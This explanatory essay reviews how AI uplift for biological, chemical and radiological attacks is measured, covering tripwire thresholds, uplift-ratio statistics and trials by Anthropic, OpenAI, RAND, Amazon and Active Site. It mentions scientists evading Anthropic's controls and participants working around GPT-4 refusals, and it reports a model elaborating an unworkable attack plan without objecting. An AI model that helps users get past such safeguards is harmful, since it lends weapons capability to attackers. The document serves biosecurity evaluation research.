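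In the last two cases the work went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic had designed the safeguard to stop novices from making known weapons of catastrophic potential, but these were specialists working on something else. The cases show how a threshold set for one class of attacker can miss others. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has checked.

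The cases show that trained people want this help and that some will evade controls to get it. There is no measure of uplift, because nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved with other tools. Anthropic identifies no harm that Claude made possible, and says it does not take the cases as evidence of imminent biological threats.

They don't establish a link to a weapons programme either. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that it was impossible to determine how the research related, if at all, to such a programme. The scientists might have hidden their activity for secrecy, or they might just have wanted the best tools available. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before its release, told Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, that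 the findings were "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI, a claim that goes further than the published evidence. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic says its evaluations clearly showed that older models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level needed to meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can no longer say this of its current models. Yet one of the five scientists kept using models from the weakest class for weeks. A specialist can evidently find a model worth using long before it is good enough to make a new harm possible, so use alone is poor evidence that a model has reached the minimum capability for harm.

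### Can anyone find the minimum?

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can observe the minimum capability it depends on. Measuring it directly would mean giving people more and more help until they succeeded in causing terrible harm, and a proxy task measures it only indirectly.

Anterola and colleagues estimated expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by each attempt's chance of success and the harm each success causes. They worked through this calculation for cybersecurity, but most of the inputs were their own illustrative estimates. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any numerical threshold.

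Their formula also shows that there is no sharp threshold for "enough" capability. Ten attackers with a 10% chance each would produce one success on average, while a thousand with a 1% chance each would produce ten. So a model that almost every novice fails with could still be the more dangerous one if it leads enough people to try. Anyone stating a minimum must first choose what chance of success counts as enough.

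The minimum capability sufficient for harm also changes over time. Karnofsky notes that the biological risk depends on society's precautions as well as on AI, including how well society restricts access to key materials and technologies. An attacker would need more help if these controls were stricter and less if they had a gap. New tools can also change the minimum. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model might fail a bottleneck test with today's tools but pass it with tools released later. A developer's correct measurement of the minimum could therefore be wrong within months, even if its model hasn't changed.

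Someone also has to decide what attackers lack, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a structured way to ask experts. For each part of a risk model, they estimate the effect of AI at five levels of capability, each represented by a benchmark task. They first answer alone, then discuss their answers and estimate again, and the researchers combine the second estimates. This should reduce overconfidence and make disagreements visible, but it can't supply facts that none of the experts have, and few of them will have watched anyone attempt the harm in question.

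Uncertainty of this kind can favour the developer. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a developer needs evidence about the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, but can cite a single missing step to conclude that it hasn't. The post proposes warning levels below the main threshold, based on measurements such as how long people take to complete a task or how often someone has to correct the model. Developers would have to commit in advance to acting on this partial evidence, although it would not reveal the true minimum.

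### Deciding with upper and lower limits

Defenders of the approach can reply that a decision rarely requires the exact minimum. Suppose the evidence suggests that a novice needs between 30 and 50 points. If evaluators have good reason to think that nobody could get more than 20 out of a model, they can rule out the harm. If novices already get 55, the model needs strong safeguards. The choice is hard only for models in between, and for those the developer can gather more evidence or take precautions in the meantime.

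Engineers deal with many quantities they can't measure precisely in this way, and it seems right here too. But one side of the comparison is harder than the other, because a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that security measures must guard against at least what a model has demonstrated, but how much further they should go is uncertain. Evaluators have to add a safety margin based on judgement to say that nobody could get more than 20 points.

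Karnofsky suggests an experiment that could narrow the range for the minimum capability sufficient for harm. Researchers would ask human experts to advise novices remotely on a safe proxy task, as a future AI might. If the novices succeeded, expert advice would be enough for that task, and the minimum could be no higher. If they failed, perhaps because they lacked hands-on skill, the minimum would probably be higher than such advice can provide. Researchers could run this experiment before any model can advise that well. A human expert is an imperfect substitute for a model, which can answer at any hour and as many times as needed, but the experiment would still be a much better guide than guessing.

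### Karnofsky's tripwires

Karnofsky's paper is the most explicit attempt to turn this reasoning into thresholds. He uses "tripwire capability" to mean a capability threshold that would trigger strong and potentially costly safeguards. He looked for capabilities that might emerge fairly soon, were plausibly connected to a threat, could guide the design of tests and would require safeguards that are hard to build. They also had to carry a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion.

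Three of his six tripwires specify whose abilities would change. The first concerns a person with a college education, moderate time and money, and no deep expertise. An AI would cross it if it could advise that person as effectively as a human expert would, giving them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The other two concern state programmes with moderate resources. An AI would cross one by bringing several such programmes up to the level of a top weapons team in 2023, and the other by raising such a state's technical cyber operations to the level of the leading intelligence services.

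The remaining tripwires describe a large change in output without specifying an attacker. They cover much faster discovery of valuable software flaws, much cheaper professional persuasion, and the automation or dramatic acceleration of AI research.

Karnofsky pairs the tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that developers could in principle run and use within about a year, even if doing so would be difficult and expensive. For the novice, this might mean having the AI guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Cheaper tests should cover skills needed to pass the limit eval. A model that fails a cheaper test probably lacks the dangerous capability, but one that passes may still be far from it. A model that passes the limit eval might still be unable to cause harm in the real world, but the developer would have no practical way left to find out,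 so Karnofsky argues that it should assume a strong possibility of danger.

This is more useful than a phrase like "meaningfully improved assistance" because a tester can work out who should be in the study and what they should try to do. He also looked to the Nth Country Experiment for a way to test trained people. In that experiment, an American weapons laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information.

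The evidence for the thresholds themselves is weaker. Karnofsky calls the paper a sketch and says none of the threat models behind it had reached the point of an in-depth public report. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, companies that his thresholds would affect.

Anthropic's earlier policy also required safeguards for each capability level, but the company abandoned many of those commitments in February 2026. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary by TheZvi, reports that Karnofsky supported the change and maintains that making specific commitments was a mistake. His view concerns whether companies should bind themselves in advance. A threshold can still be a good guess about where danger begins even if no company promises to act on it.

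Karnofsky's tripwires are probably too high to serve as estimates of the minimum. He mostly chose capabilities comparable to those of human experts, partly to avoid speculation, but an attacker who is missing one step may not need an adviser that good. He acknowledges that significant risks in cybersecurity could emerge from more limited capabilities than the ones he describes. A model could therefore give some attackers all the help they need before it reached any of his six tripwires.

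## How much do models help people with harmful tasks on paper and on screen?

Karnofsky's experiment would use human experts to stand in for a future AI. Researchers can also give people an existing model and measure how much it helps. Most of these uplift studies have used written plans, written laboratory instructions or questions answered at a computer, since these are cheaper and safer than laboratory work.

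### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker in the threat model, such as students who have taken a biology course. They randomly assign each participant to the baseline group or to a group that has the model as well as the ordinary tools, and give both groups the same task and the same amount of time. Without random assignment, more skilled or motivated people might end up with the model, and the researchers would mistake the effect of their skill or motivation for uplift.

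Experts grade the work without knowing who had the model, so that their expectations don't affect the scores. This blinding is hard to guarantee because models have a recognisable style. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that people with a model wrote longer answers and more often set them out as step-by-step lists. Participants always know whether they have a model, which may affect how hard they try.

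The ordinary tools also keep changing. Google now puts AI-written summaries above its search results, so Zhang, Knight and colleagues told the baseline group to use a view without them. Anthropic measured success in 2025 against the tools available in 2023. Uplift measured against older tools includes everything that AI has added since then. A developer that uses today's tools as the baseline could find little uplift because earlier models had already provided most of it.

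In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Michelle Vaccaro and three colleagues at MIT propose a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. Suppose people score 20 out of 100 by themselves and the model scores 60 by itself. If people with the model also score 60, they may just be passing on its answers. If they score 40, they are losing some of what the model could provide. If they score 80, they are adding something of their own. Researchers can't tell these cases apart without testing the model alone.

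### The uplift ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a simple measure of uplift:

*U* = (performance of person with model) / (performance of person alone)

Suppose people write instructions for repairing a washing machine, and a mechanic marks each set out of 100. People with only a search engine average 20, and people who also have a model average 50. *U* is 50/20, or 2.5. A value of 1 would mean the model made no difference.

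Vaccaro and colleagues also define a synergy ratio, which divides the same score by the better of the person alone and the model alone. If the model scores 60 on the washing machine by itself, this ratio is 50/60, or about 0.83. The model helped these people a great deal, but they would have scored higher by submitting its answer unchanged.

*U* has no units, so it is easy to compare across tasks, but it can mislead at both ends of the scale. If nobody in the baseline group succeeds, the ratio is undefined. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this case as infinite uplift. They take it as a sign that the model has made something newly possible and that the result needs the closest scrutiny. In a small study, though, this result may depend on one person. If one of 20 people succeeds with the model and none of 20 succeeds without it, *U* is infinite. If one person in the baseline group had also succeeded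 by luck, *U* would have been 1.

The ratio can also be large when both scores are tiny. Someone who goes from 0.2 to 1 out of 100 on the washing machine has a *U* of 5 and still can't repair it. Someone who starts at 50 can never have a *U* above 2, yet going from 50 to 80 might be enough to fix the machine. The ratio alone therefore can't show whether anyone has reached the minimum sufficient capability. For that we need both scores and some idea of what score is enough.

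### The first studies

In January 2024, two studies tested whether the models of 2023 helped people plan biological attacks. In one, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts scored how viable the plans were. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, *U* was 0.94, so the teams with a model did slightly worse, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. RAND concluded that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. With only four to six teams in each condition, however, the study could have detected only a very large change.

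The second study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had 100 participants. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone completed five research tasks, each about a different stage of creating a biological threat. The tasks also involved different biological agents, so that nobody learned a complete process by taking part.

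Experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the uplift as "at most" mild. It also warned that the completeness scores might partly reflect that models tend to write down every relevant detail, while people using a search engine may not record every detail they find.

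The biologists seem to have gained more than the students, but OpenAI also gave them a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the model version. Some participants in both groups hardly used the model, and nobody could use it with web browsing or other tools.

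OpenAI tried to find a level that might be enough for harm by counting how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, although only a 10 meant that they had completed the task. More people reached 8 with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the difference was not significant. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not know what level of access to information would be dangerous. It also found that much dangerous information was already easy to find online, which suggests that a lack of laboratory access and expertise is more likely to be the main obstacle. If so, the study measured help with getting information, which was not what stopped most attackers.

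Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies had too many limitations to be conclusive and were more useful as guides to future research.

### Why a non-significant result does not show safety

A difference is usually called statistically significant if a difference at least as large would appear less than 5% of the time when the model has no effect. A study can find no significant difference because the model doesn't help or because the study is too small to detect the help. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size.

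Suppose 4% of people can do a task unaided and a model raises this to 20%, so *U* is 5. A study with 25 people in each group has less than a 50% chance of detecting the effect. It would need roughly 105 in each group for a 95% chance. If the model raises success from 1% to 5%, *U* is still 5, but the study needs about 470 people in each group for the same 95% chance. Small studies are therefore least likely to detect a given *U* when success is rare, as we would expect it to be for a catastrophic attack.

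OpenAI's data contain an example of the problem. According to *Uplift*, a newsletter essay, the psychologist Gary Marcus found that, on one of the five tasks, four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 succeeded, compared with one of the 25 without it. That is a *U* of 4. But if five people were going to succeed whatever tools they had, chance alone would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Marcus also chose this task after seeing the results, and with several tasks to choose from, one was likely to look worrying. The result is too weak to show that GPT-4 helped or to rule it out.

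Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift studies should guard more against missing a real danger than against false alarms, which reverses the usual priority in behavioural science. They recommend that researchers decide before they begin on the smallest effect that would matter for safety, for example a *U* of 5 or more, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Later studies often fall short of this. Even the 153-person laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on its main sequence of tasks.

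For some people, the smallest effect that matters is a *U* well below 5. On the invented scale, the person who becomes able to do the task by going from 35 points to 45 has a *U* of only about 1.3, which a study designed to detect a fivefold gain could easily miss. The smallest effect that matters depends on where the person starts, so a study of trained biologists needs a lower figure than a study of novices.

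Corrections for multiple comparisons can also hide an effect. Researchers who test many outcomes will find some differences by chance, so they usually require stronger evidence for each one. OpenAI did this, and noted that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that outcome. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting results with and without the correction. This seems sensible, since readers can then see when a reassuring conclusion depends on the correction.

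To claim that a model is safe, researchers need an equivalence test. They state in advance how large an effect they would consider harmless, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. Suppose they decide that a *U* below 1.5 is harmless. An estimate of 1.1 supports the claim if the plausible range runs from 0.9 to 1.3, but not if it runs from 0.4 to 3. Both results would be "not significant" in an ordinary test, but only the first would pass the equivalence test. Someone still has to justify the choice of 1.5.

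### Anthropic's written-plan trials

Few developers have run such studies on their newer models. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic. Anthropic described the design in the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed marking scheme.

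The internet group averaged 25%, compared with 42% for people with Sonnet 4 (an uplift ratio of 1.70) and 63% for people with Opus 4 (a ratio of 2.53). Vaccaro and colleagues report that only the gain from Opus 4 was significant. Every participant's plan still contained at least one critical failure.

Anthropic had set two thresholds in advance. A ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more, or a gain of at least 80 percentage points, would mean significant additional risk. Because the internet group scored 25%, the upper threshold was impossible to reach. Even perfect plans would have given a ratio of 4 and a gain of 75 points. The lower threshold corresponded to a score of 70%, and Opus 4 was seven points below it. The ratio would have passed 2.8 if the internet group had averaged 22%, a small change for a group of ten people or fewer. Anthropic treated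 the result as too close to the lower threshold to rule out the capability, which is reasonable given how uncertain the data are.

The marking scheme also affected the measured uplift. An earlier system card reported an uplift of 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated scheme. We should be careful about reading much into a ratio of 2.5 when a change in marking can move another model's ratio by more than half a point.

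Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company removes safeguards to assess the most its models can do. But the people using the models in its trials are ordinary participants with two days to work. The trials therefore measure the help participants actually get from a model close to its full ability, which is a good match for a novice who obtains an unrestricted model. They don't measure how much help the same novice could get after months of practice.

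Later trials tested people with more training. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift ratio of 1.97 on a written virology task. In April 2026, Anthropic published a similar trial of Claude Mythos Preview with PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or defence work. They had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure. The marking scheme included 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

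| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and even the best attempt had two critical failures. Some of the differences between models may come from the test conditions, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

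Counting critical failures comes closer to measuring the minimum sufficient capability than averaging marks, because a protocol can earn most of the marks and still be useless due to one mistake. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable. That threshold is cautious, since a protocol with one critical failure still doesn't work, but it allows a warning before people can write working protocols.

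The biologists did about as well with Mythos Preview as the model did alone, so there is little sign that they failed to get the information it could provide. The comparison is rough because the model had extra tools and made only five attempts when it worked alone.

One workable plan might be enough for an attack, so an average can hide the result that matters most. In another trial of Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore looked at individual results. Ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours to write a plan for a catastrophic biological scenario. Even one plan would have counted as notable if it was both credible and substantially better because of the model. The graders found no such plan, but they did find cases where the model developed a participant's unworkable idea in detail without objecting. A user who can't recognise a bad idea may therefore end up with a longer plan that is no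 more likely to work.

By June 2026, Anthropic had judged that a newer model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The trials have not grown in size to match the importance of these judgements. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, urged Anthropic to run larger human studies.

### Stronger results with novices

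AISI has reported that models help non-experts a lot. According to CSIS, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds rarely means that 4.7 times as many people succeed. The table shows what the same odds ratio would mean at three hypothetical starting success rates.

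| Success with the internet alone | Success with the model | *U* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

Nearly everyone still fails in the first case, while most people succeed in the last. Still, "feasible" is a better measure than a higher mark, because it is a judgement about whether the protocol could work. AISI's result is evidence that a model can help some non-experts write a workable protocol. CSIS points out that the result concerns writing and doesn't show that anyone could carry out the work.

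Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had a technical background and could program, and most completed a single computing task, either with or without AI. Those with AI access could use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

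The novices did better with models on seven of the eight sets. Their overall accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices' average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the 22.2% that experts scored using the internet. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

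The exception was a long virology task, on which people scored 58% without models and 53% with them. All the participants had received the main scientific paper they needed, so a model had less to add. Part of the instructions was also missing by mistake. The result fits the idea of a bottleneck, where a model helps a great deal if the hard part is finding the right source, but much less once everyone has that source.

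The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench the figures were 61% and 42%. Realised assistance was therefore well below the peak here, unlike in Anthropic's trial with trained biologists. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so these novices could have improved by trusting the models more often. Novices with models did better than the best model alone on at least one test, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. They scored 28%, compared with the model's 21%.

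Trusting the model more is also risky, because novices can't easily tell when it is wrong. When participants said they were completely certain, those with models were right only about 45% of the time, and those without were right about 35% of the time. A confident mistake loses one mark on a quiz, but it could ruin all the later steps of a long procedure.

About 90% of the participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. Zhang, Knight and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. That goes too far, because the participants were answering test questions, and a model may reasonably answer a virology question that it would refuse as part of an explicit plan for an attack.

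### Expert-level help without uplift

One of the largest studies, Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 people with little relevant training write plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some worked with an unreleased model from the start, and some had only internet search. A third group planned with internet search on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

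The Amazon team decided in advance what would count as material uplift. At least one measure of quality had to improve significantly, after a correction for multiple comparisons, and by at least 10% of its range. The improvement had to appear both in plans that people wrote from scratch with the model and in plans they revised with it. Only the radiological plans met this test.

Experts rated the model's instruction as at least expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones. A test of the model alone might have ranked the two fields as equally dangerous, but the uplift study found a clear difference between them. This is good evidence that expert-level answers do not by themselves show that a model gives people more than they could find elsewhere.

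The Amazon team also compared the experts' estimates of a plan's chance of success with thresholds based on how often known attacks had succeeded. On the lowest of the experts' average estimates, the model-assisted radiological plans had a 23% chance of delivering a weapon, and the biological plans 7%. Only the radiological plans passed both thresholds for their field, one for delivering a weapon and one for causing mass casualties. Using these thresholds is a more direct attempt to identify a sufficient level of capability than most studies make. The team still needed the comparison with internet search, because a plan might have a good chance of success for reasons unrelated to the model.

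Some of the improvement in revised plans may have come from the extra time, because nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model. But the requirement for two significant improvements is strict, so the study could have missed a real effect in the other fields. The chemical plans, for example, showed some improvement in practical planning after revision but none in their science. Amazon says that it added safeguards before release and that the model no longer met the test.

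### The problem with proxy tasks

All these tasks are proxies, and people can improve at a proxy without becoming more able to cause harm. Nobody carried out the Amazon participants' plans, so the 23% is an expert's guess about what would happen. A written plan doesn't show whether its author could obtain the materials, do the physical work, notice when something had gone wrong and keep going for months. If one of these is the bottleneck, a large gain in the quality of plans may barely change the chance of an attack.

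These tests can also underestimate the danger. OpenAI's participants had five hours, no collaborators and a model without tools. A real attacker could have more time, collaborators and a model with tools, so a poor result doesn't show that a more determined person would fail. A study of novices may also considerably underestimate the danger from someone who has a laboratory and the skill to use it, and whose main obstacle is the written plan.

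Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to choose better proxies. Researchers would describe each task by features such as its complexity, the knowledge it requires and the materials involved, then calculate how similar two tasks are. They would also test whether people's results on one task predict their results on another. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring a proxy to account for more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks not used to build the prediction.

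This would improve on choosing a task because it looks relevant, but even a proxy that met the standard could leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained. The features and their weights are also only illustrations so far. A larger problem is that researchers can check the predictions only on tasks that are safe enough to run. They could show that a written protocol for a harmless procedure predicts success at that procedure in the laboratory, but they would have to assume that the same relationship holds for a weapon.

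## Does that help carry over to the laboratory?

Someone who can write a good protocol still has to carry it out. Few public studies have tested whether models help people do this, because such a study requires a laboratory, safety staff and participants who can spare days or weeks.

One of the first laboratory studies was a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to complete a safe three-day task. Five could use OpenAI's o1 as well as the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one without it. This difference could be due to chance. If four of the ten were going to succeed with any tools, at least three of them would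 end up in the model group about a quarter of the time. Observers also helped participants who got stuck.

The observations were more useful than the score because they revealed two problems that a test of written plans would have missed. While the researchers were designing the study, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT with sound and video, which often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The written answers from o1 seemed to avoid this problem, but they were so long that reading them slowed people down.

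Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should record in detail how people succeed or fail rather than aim for statistical significance, because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much. Detailed records are valuable, but they aren't enough to measure how often a model makes the difference between failure and success, because that requires many more participants.

### Active Site's trial

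The largest public trial so far had 153 participants. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most participants were undergraduates, about half of them studied a biological subject, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. After everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models, the researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so blocked requests are unlikely to explain a poor result.

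The participants came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Staff judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

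Before the trial began, the researchers had registered their main outcome, which was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models achieved this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The table also gives the results for each task, from the summary in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
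| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where a gap this large in the models' favour would appear about 6% of the time by chance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap on this task was significant, at 80% against 63%. This comparison is weaker evidence, because people who stay to the end of a study may differ from those who leave, and the researchers did not correct for having tested several outcomes.

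### What nine successes can show

The p-value for the main outcome was 0.759. If the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time. A p-value can't give the probability that the models made no difference.

The uplift ratio *U* was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The trial had only nine successes, so two more in the model group would have put that group ahead.

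The researchers had expected many more people to finish, about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group, and they chose the size of the trial accordingly. Because so few did, the trial had low statistical power. Even if the models had tripled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 73% chance of detecting the effect.

The result still contradicted many experts' expectations. In a companion survey, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had forecast success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. A true rate of 27% would have produced about 21 finishers in the model group, and there were four. So the trial is good evidence against a gain of 15 percentage points under these conditions. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but they may have been right about how much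 models multiply that number, because their forecasts implied a *U* of 2.25, which is inside the confidence interval.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's answers. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Making such predictions seems a sensible way to use a trial, since it commits people to an interpretation before anyone knows the result.

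### The pooled estimate

The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% chance of falling in that range if the statistical model's assumptions hold. The same analysis gave an 85.5% chance that AI models help at all.

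This estimate uses far more successes than the main outcome, so it is more precise. It supports the view that mid-2025 models probably gave novices modest help, and it makes a fivefold gain on a typical task very unlikely, but it doesn't exclude a doubling. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial had produced fewer successes than they expected, which is a reason to trust it less than the outcome they registered in advance.

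Modest gains on each task could also compound. If success at one task were unrelated to success at another, a 1.42-fold gain on each of three tasks would multiply the chance of succeeding at all three by almost 2.9. But people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others. The researchers' statistical model, which accounts for this, estimated a smaller 1.32-fold gain for the three core tasks together, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

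### Final success or partial progress?

The researchers also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and measured what share of each group reached each step. The share was larger in the model group for every step except the final step of assembling DNA.

The 22 steps are not independent, so the model group's lead on 21 of them is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses would be. Nobody can complete the fifth step of a task without completing the first four, so a group that starts better will tend to stay ahead at every later step. The finding is closer to four pieces of evidence, one for each task, than to 22. The researchers put the chance that models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. That is reasonably strong evidence that the models helped people begin and make progress. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about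 six days earlier, but there was no clear difference in speed on the other tasks.

From the same 153 people, we could conclude that models gave novices no advantage if we looked only at final success, or that models helped almost everywhere if we looked at partial progress. Which outcome we should use depends on what we want to know.

Final success is the right measure of whether the models of mid-2025 gave many novices enough help to finish, because a person who gets stuck at the ninth step still has no virus, just like a person who gets stuck at the fourth. Partial progress can also be misleading when the bottleneck comes at the end. On the DNA task, the model group was ahead at every step but the last and still had slightly fewer successes.

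Partial progress is more useful for judging how close people are to succeeding. Someone who now fails only at the ninth step may need only a little more help from the next model, or a few more weeks. Partial progress is also easier to measure, because many more people reach the early steps. Active Site says of its own results that when only about 6% of people complete everything, one or two lucky participants can change the answer, while a real difference is much easier to see when the success rate is near 50%.

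A developer that could choose its outcome measure after seeing the data could nearly always find one that supported its decision. Active Site avoided this problem by registering final success and a milestone for each task as outcomes in advance, although it added the 22-step analysis later. A future trial could also state in advance how much partial progress would count as a warning.

### Where did people with models go wrong?

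In November 2026, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND showed that the impression the trial gave, that people had good advice but lacked the skill to use it, was only partly true. The reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

They concentrated on the DNA task. Before doing any physical work, participants had to choose the right materials from a list and a suitable method for combining them. People can solve this problem at a computer, so a good model should be able to help a lot. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 56 requested the right ones, according to the original count, but only 12 of those 56 went on to complete the task. On those figures, more than three quarters of the people who knew what to use failed when they tried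 to do the work by hand.

But many of the 56 had requested several sets of materials, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked which materials people used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used the wrong materials and another four had used the right materials with the wrong method, so only 29 could have succeeded.

| People with models who attempted the DNA task | Original count | Recount |
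|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made the right choices before the hands-on step | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with the right choices | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and did not succeed, 31 had therefore made wrong choices before manual skill could matter, and the other 17 had made the right choices but still failed. The conversations show that the models often gave wrong advice about these choices, so the failures were partly due to that advice and not only to the novices' lack of practice.

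Not all of that help carries over. More than half of the 29 still failed, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose wrongly might have made other mistakes later. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more skilled, which would make the 41% too high an estimate for everyone else. These counts cover only the model group, so we can't use them to tell whether people with models chose better or worse than people without them.

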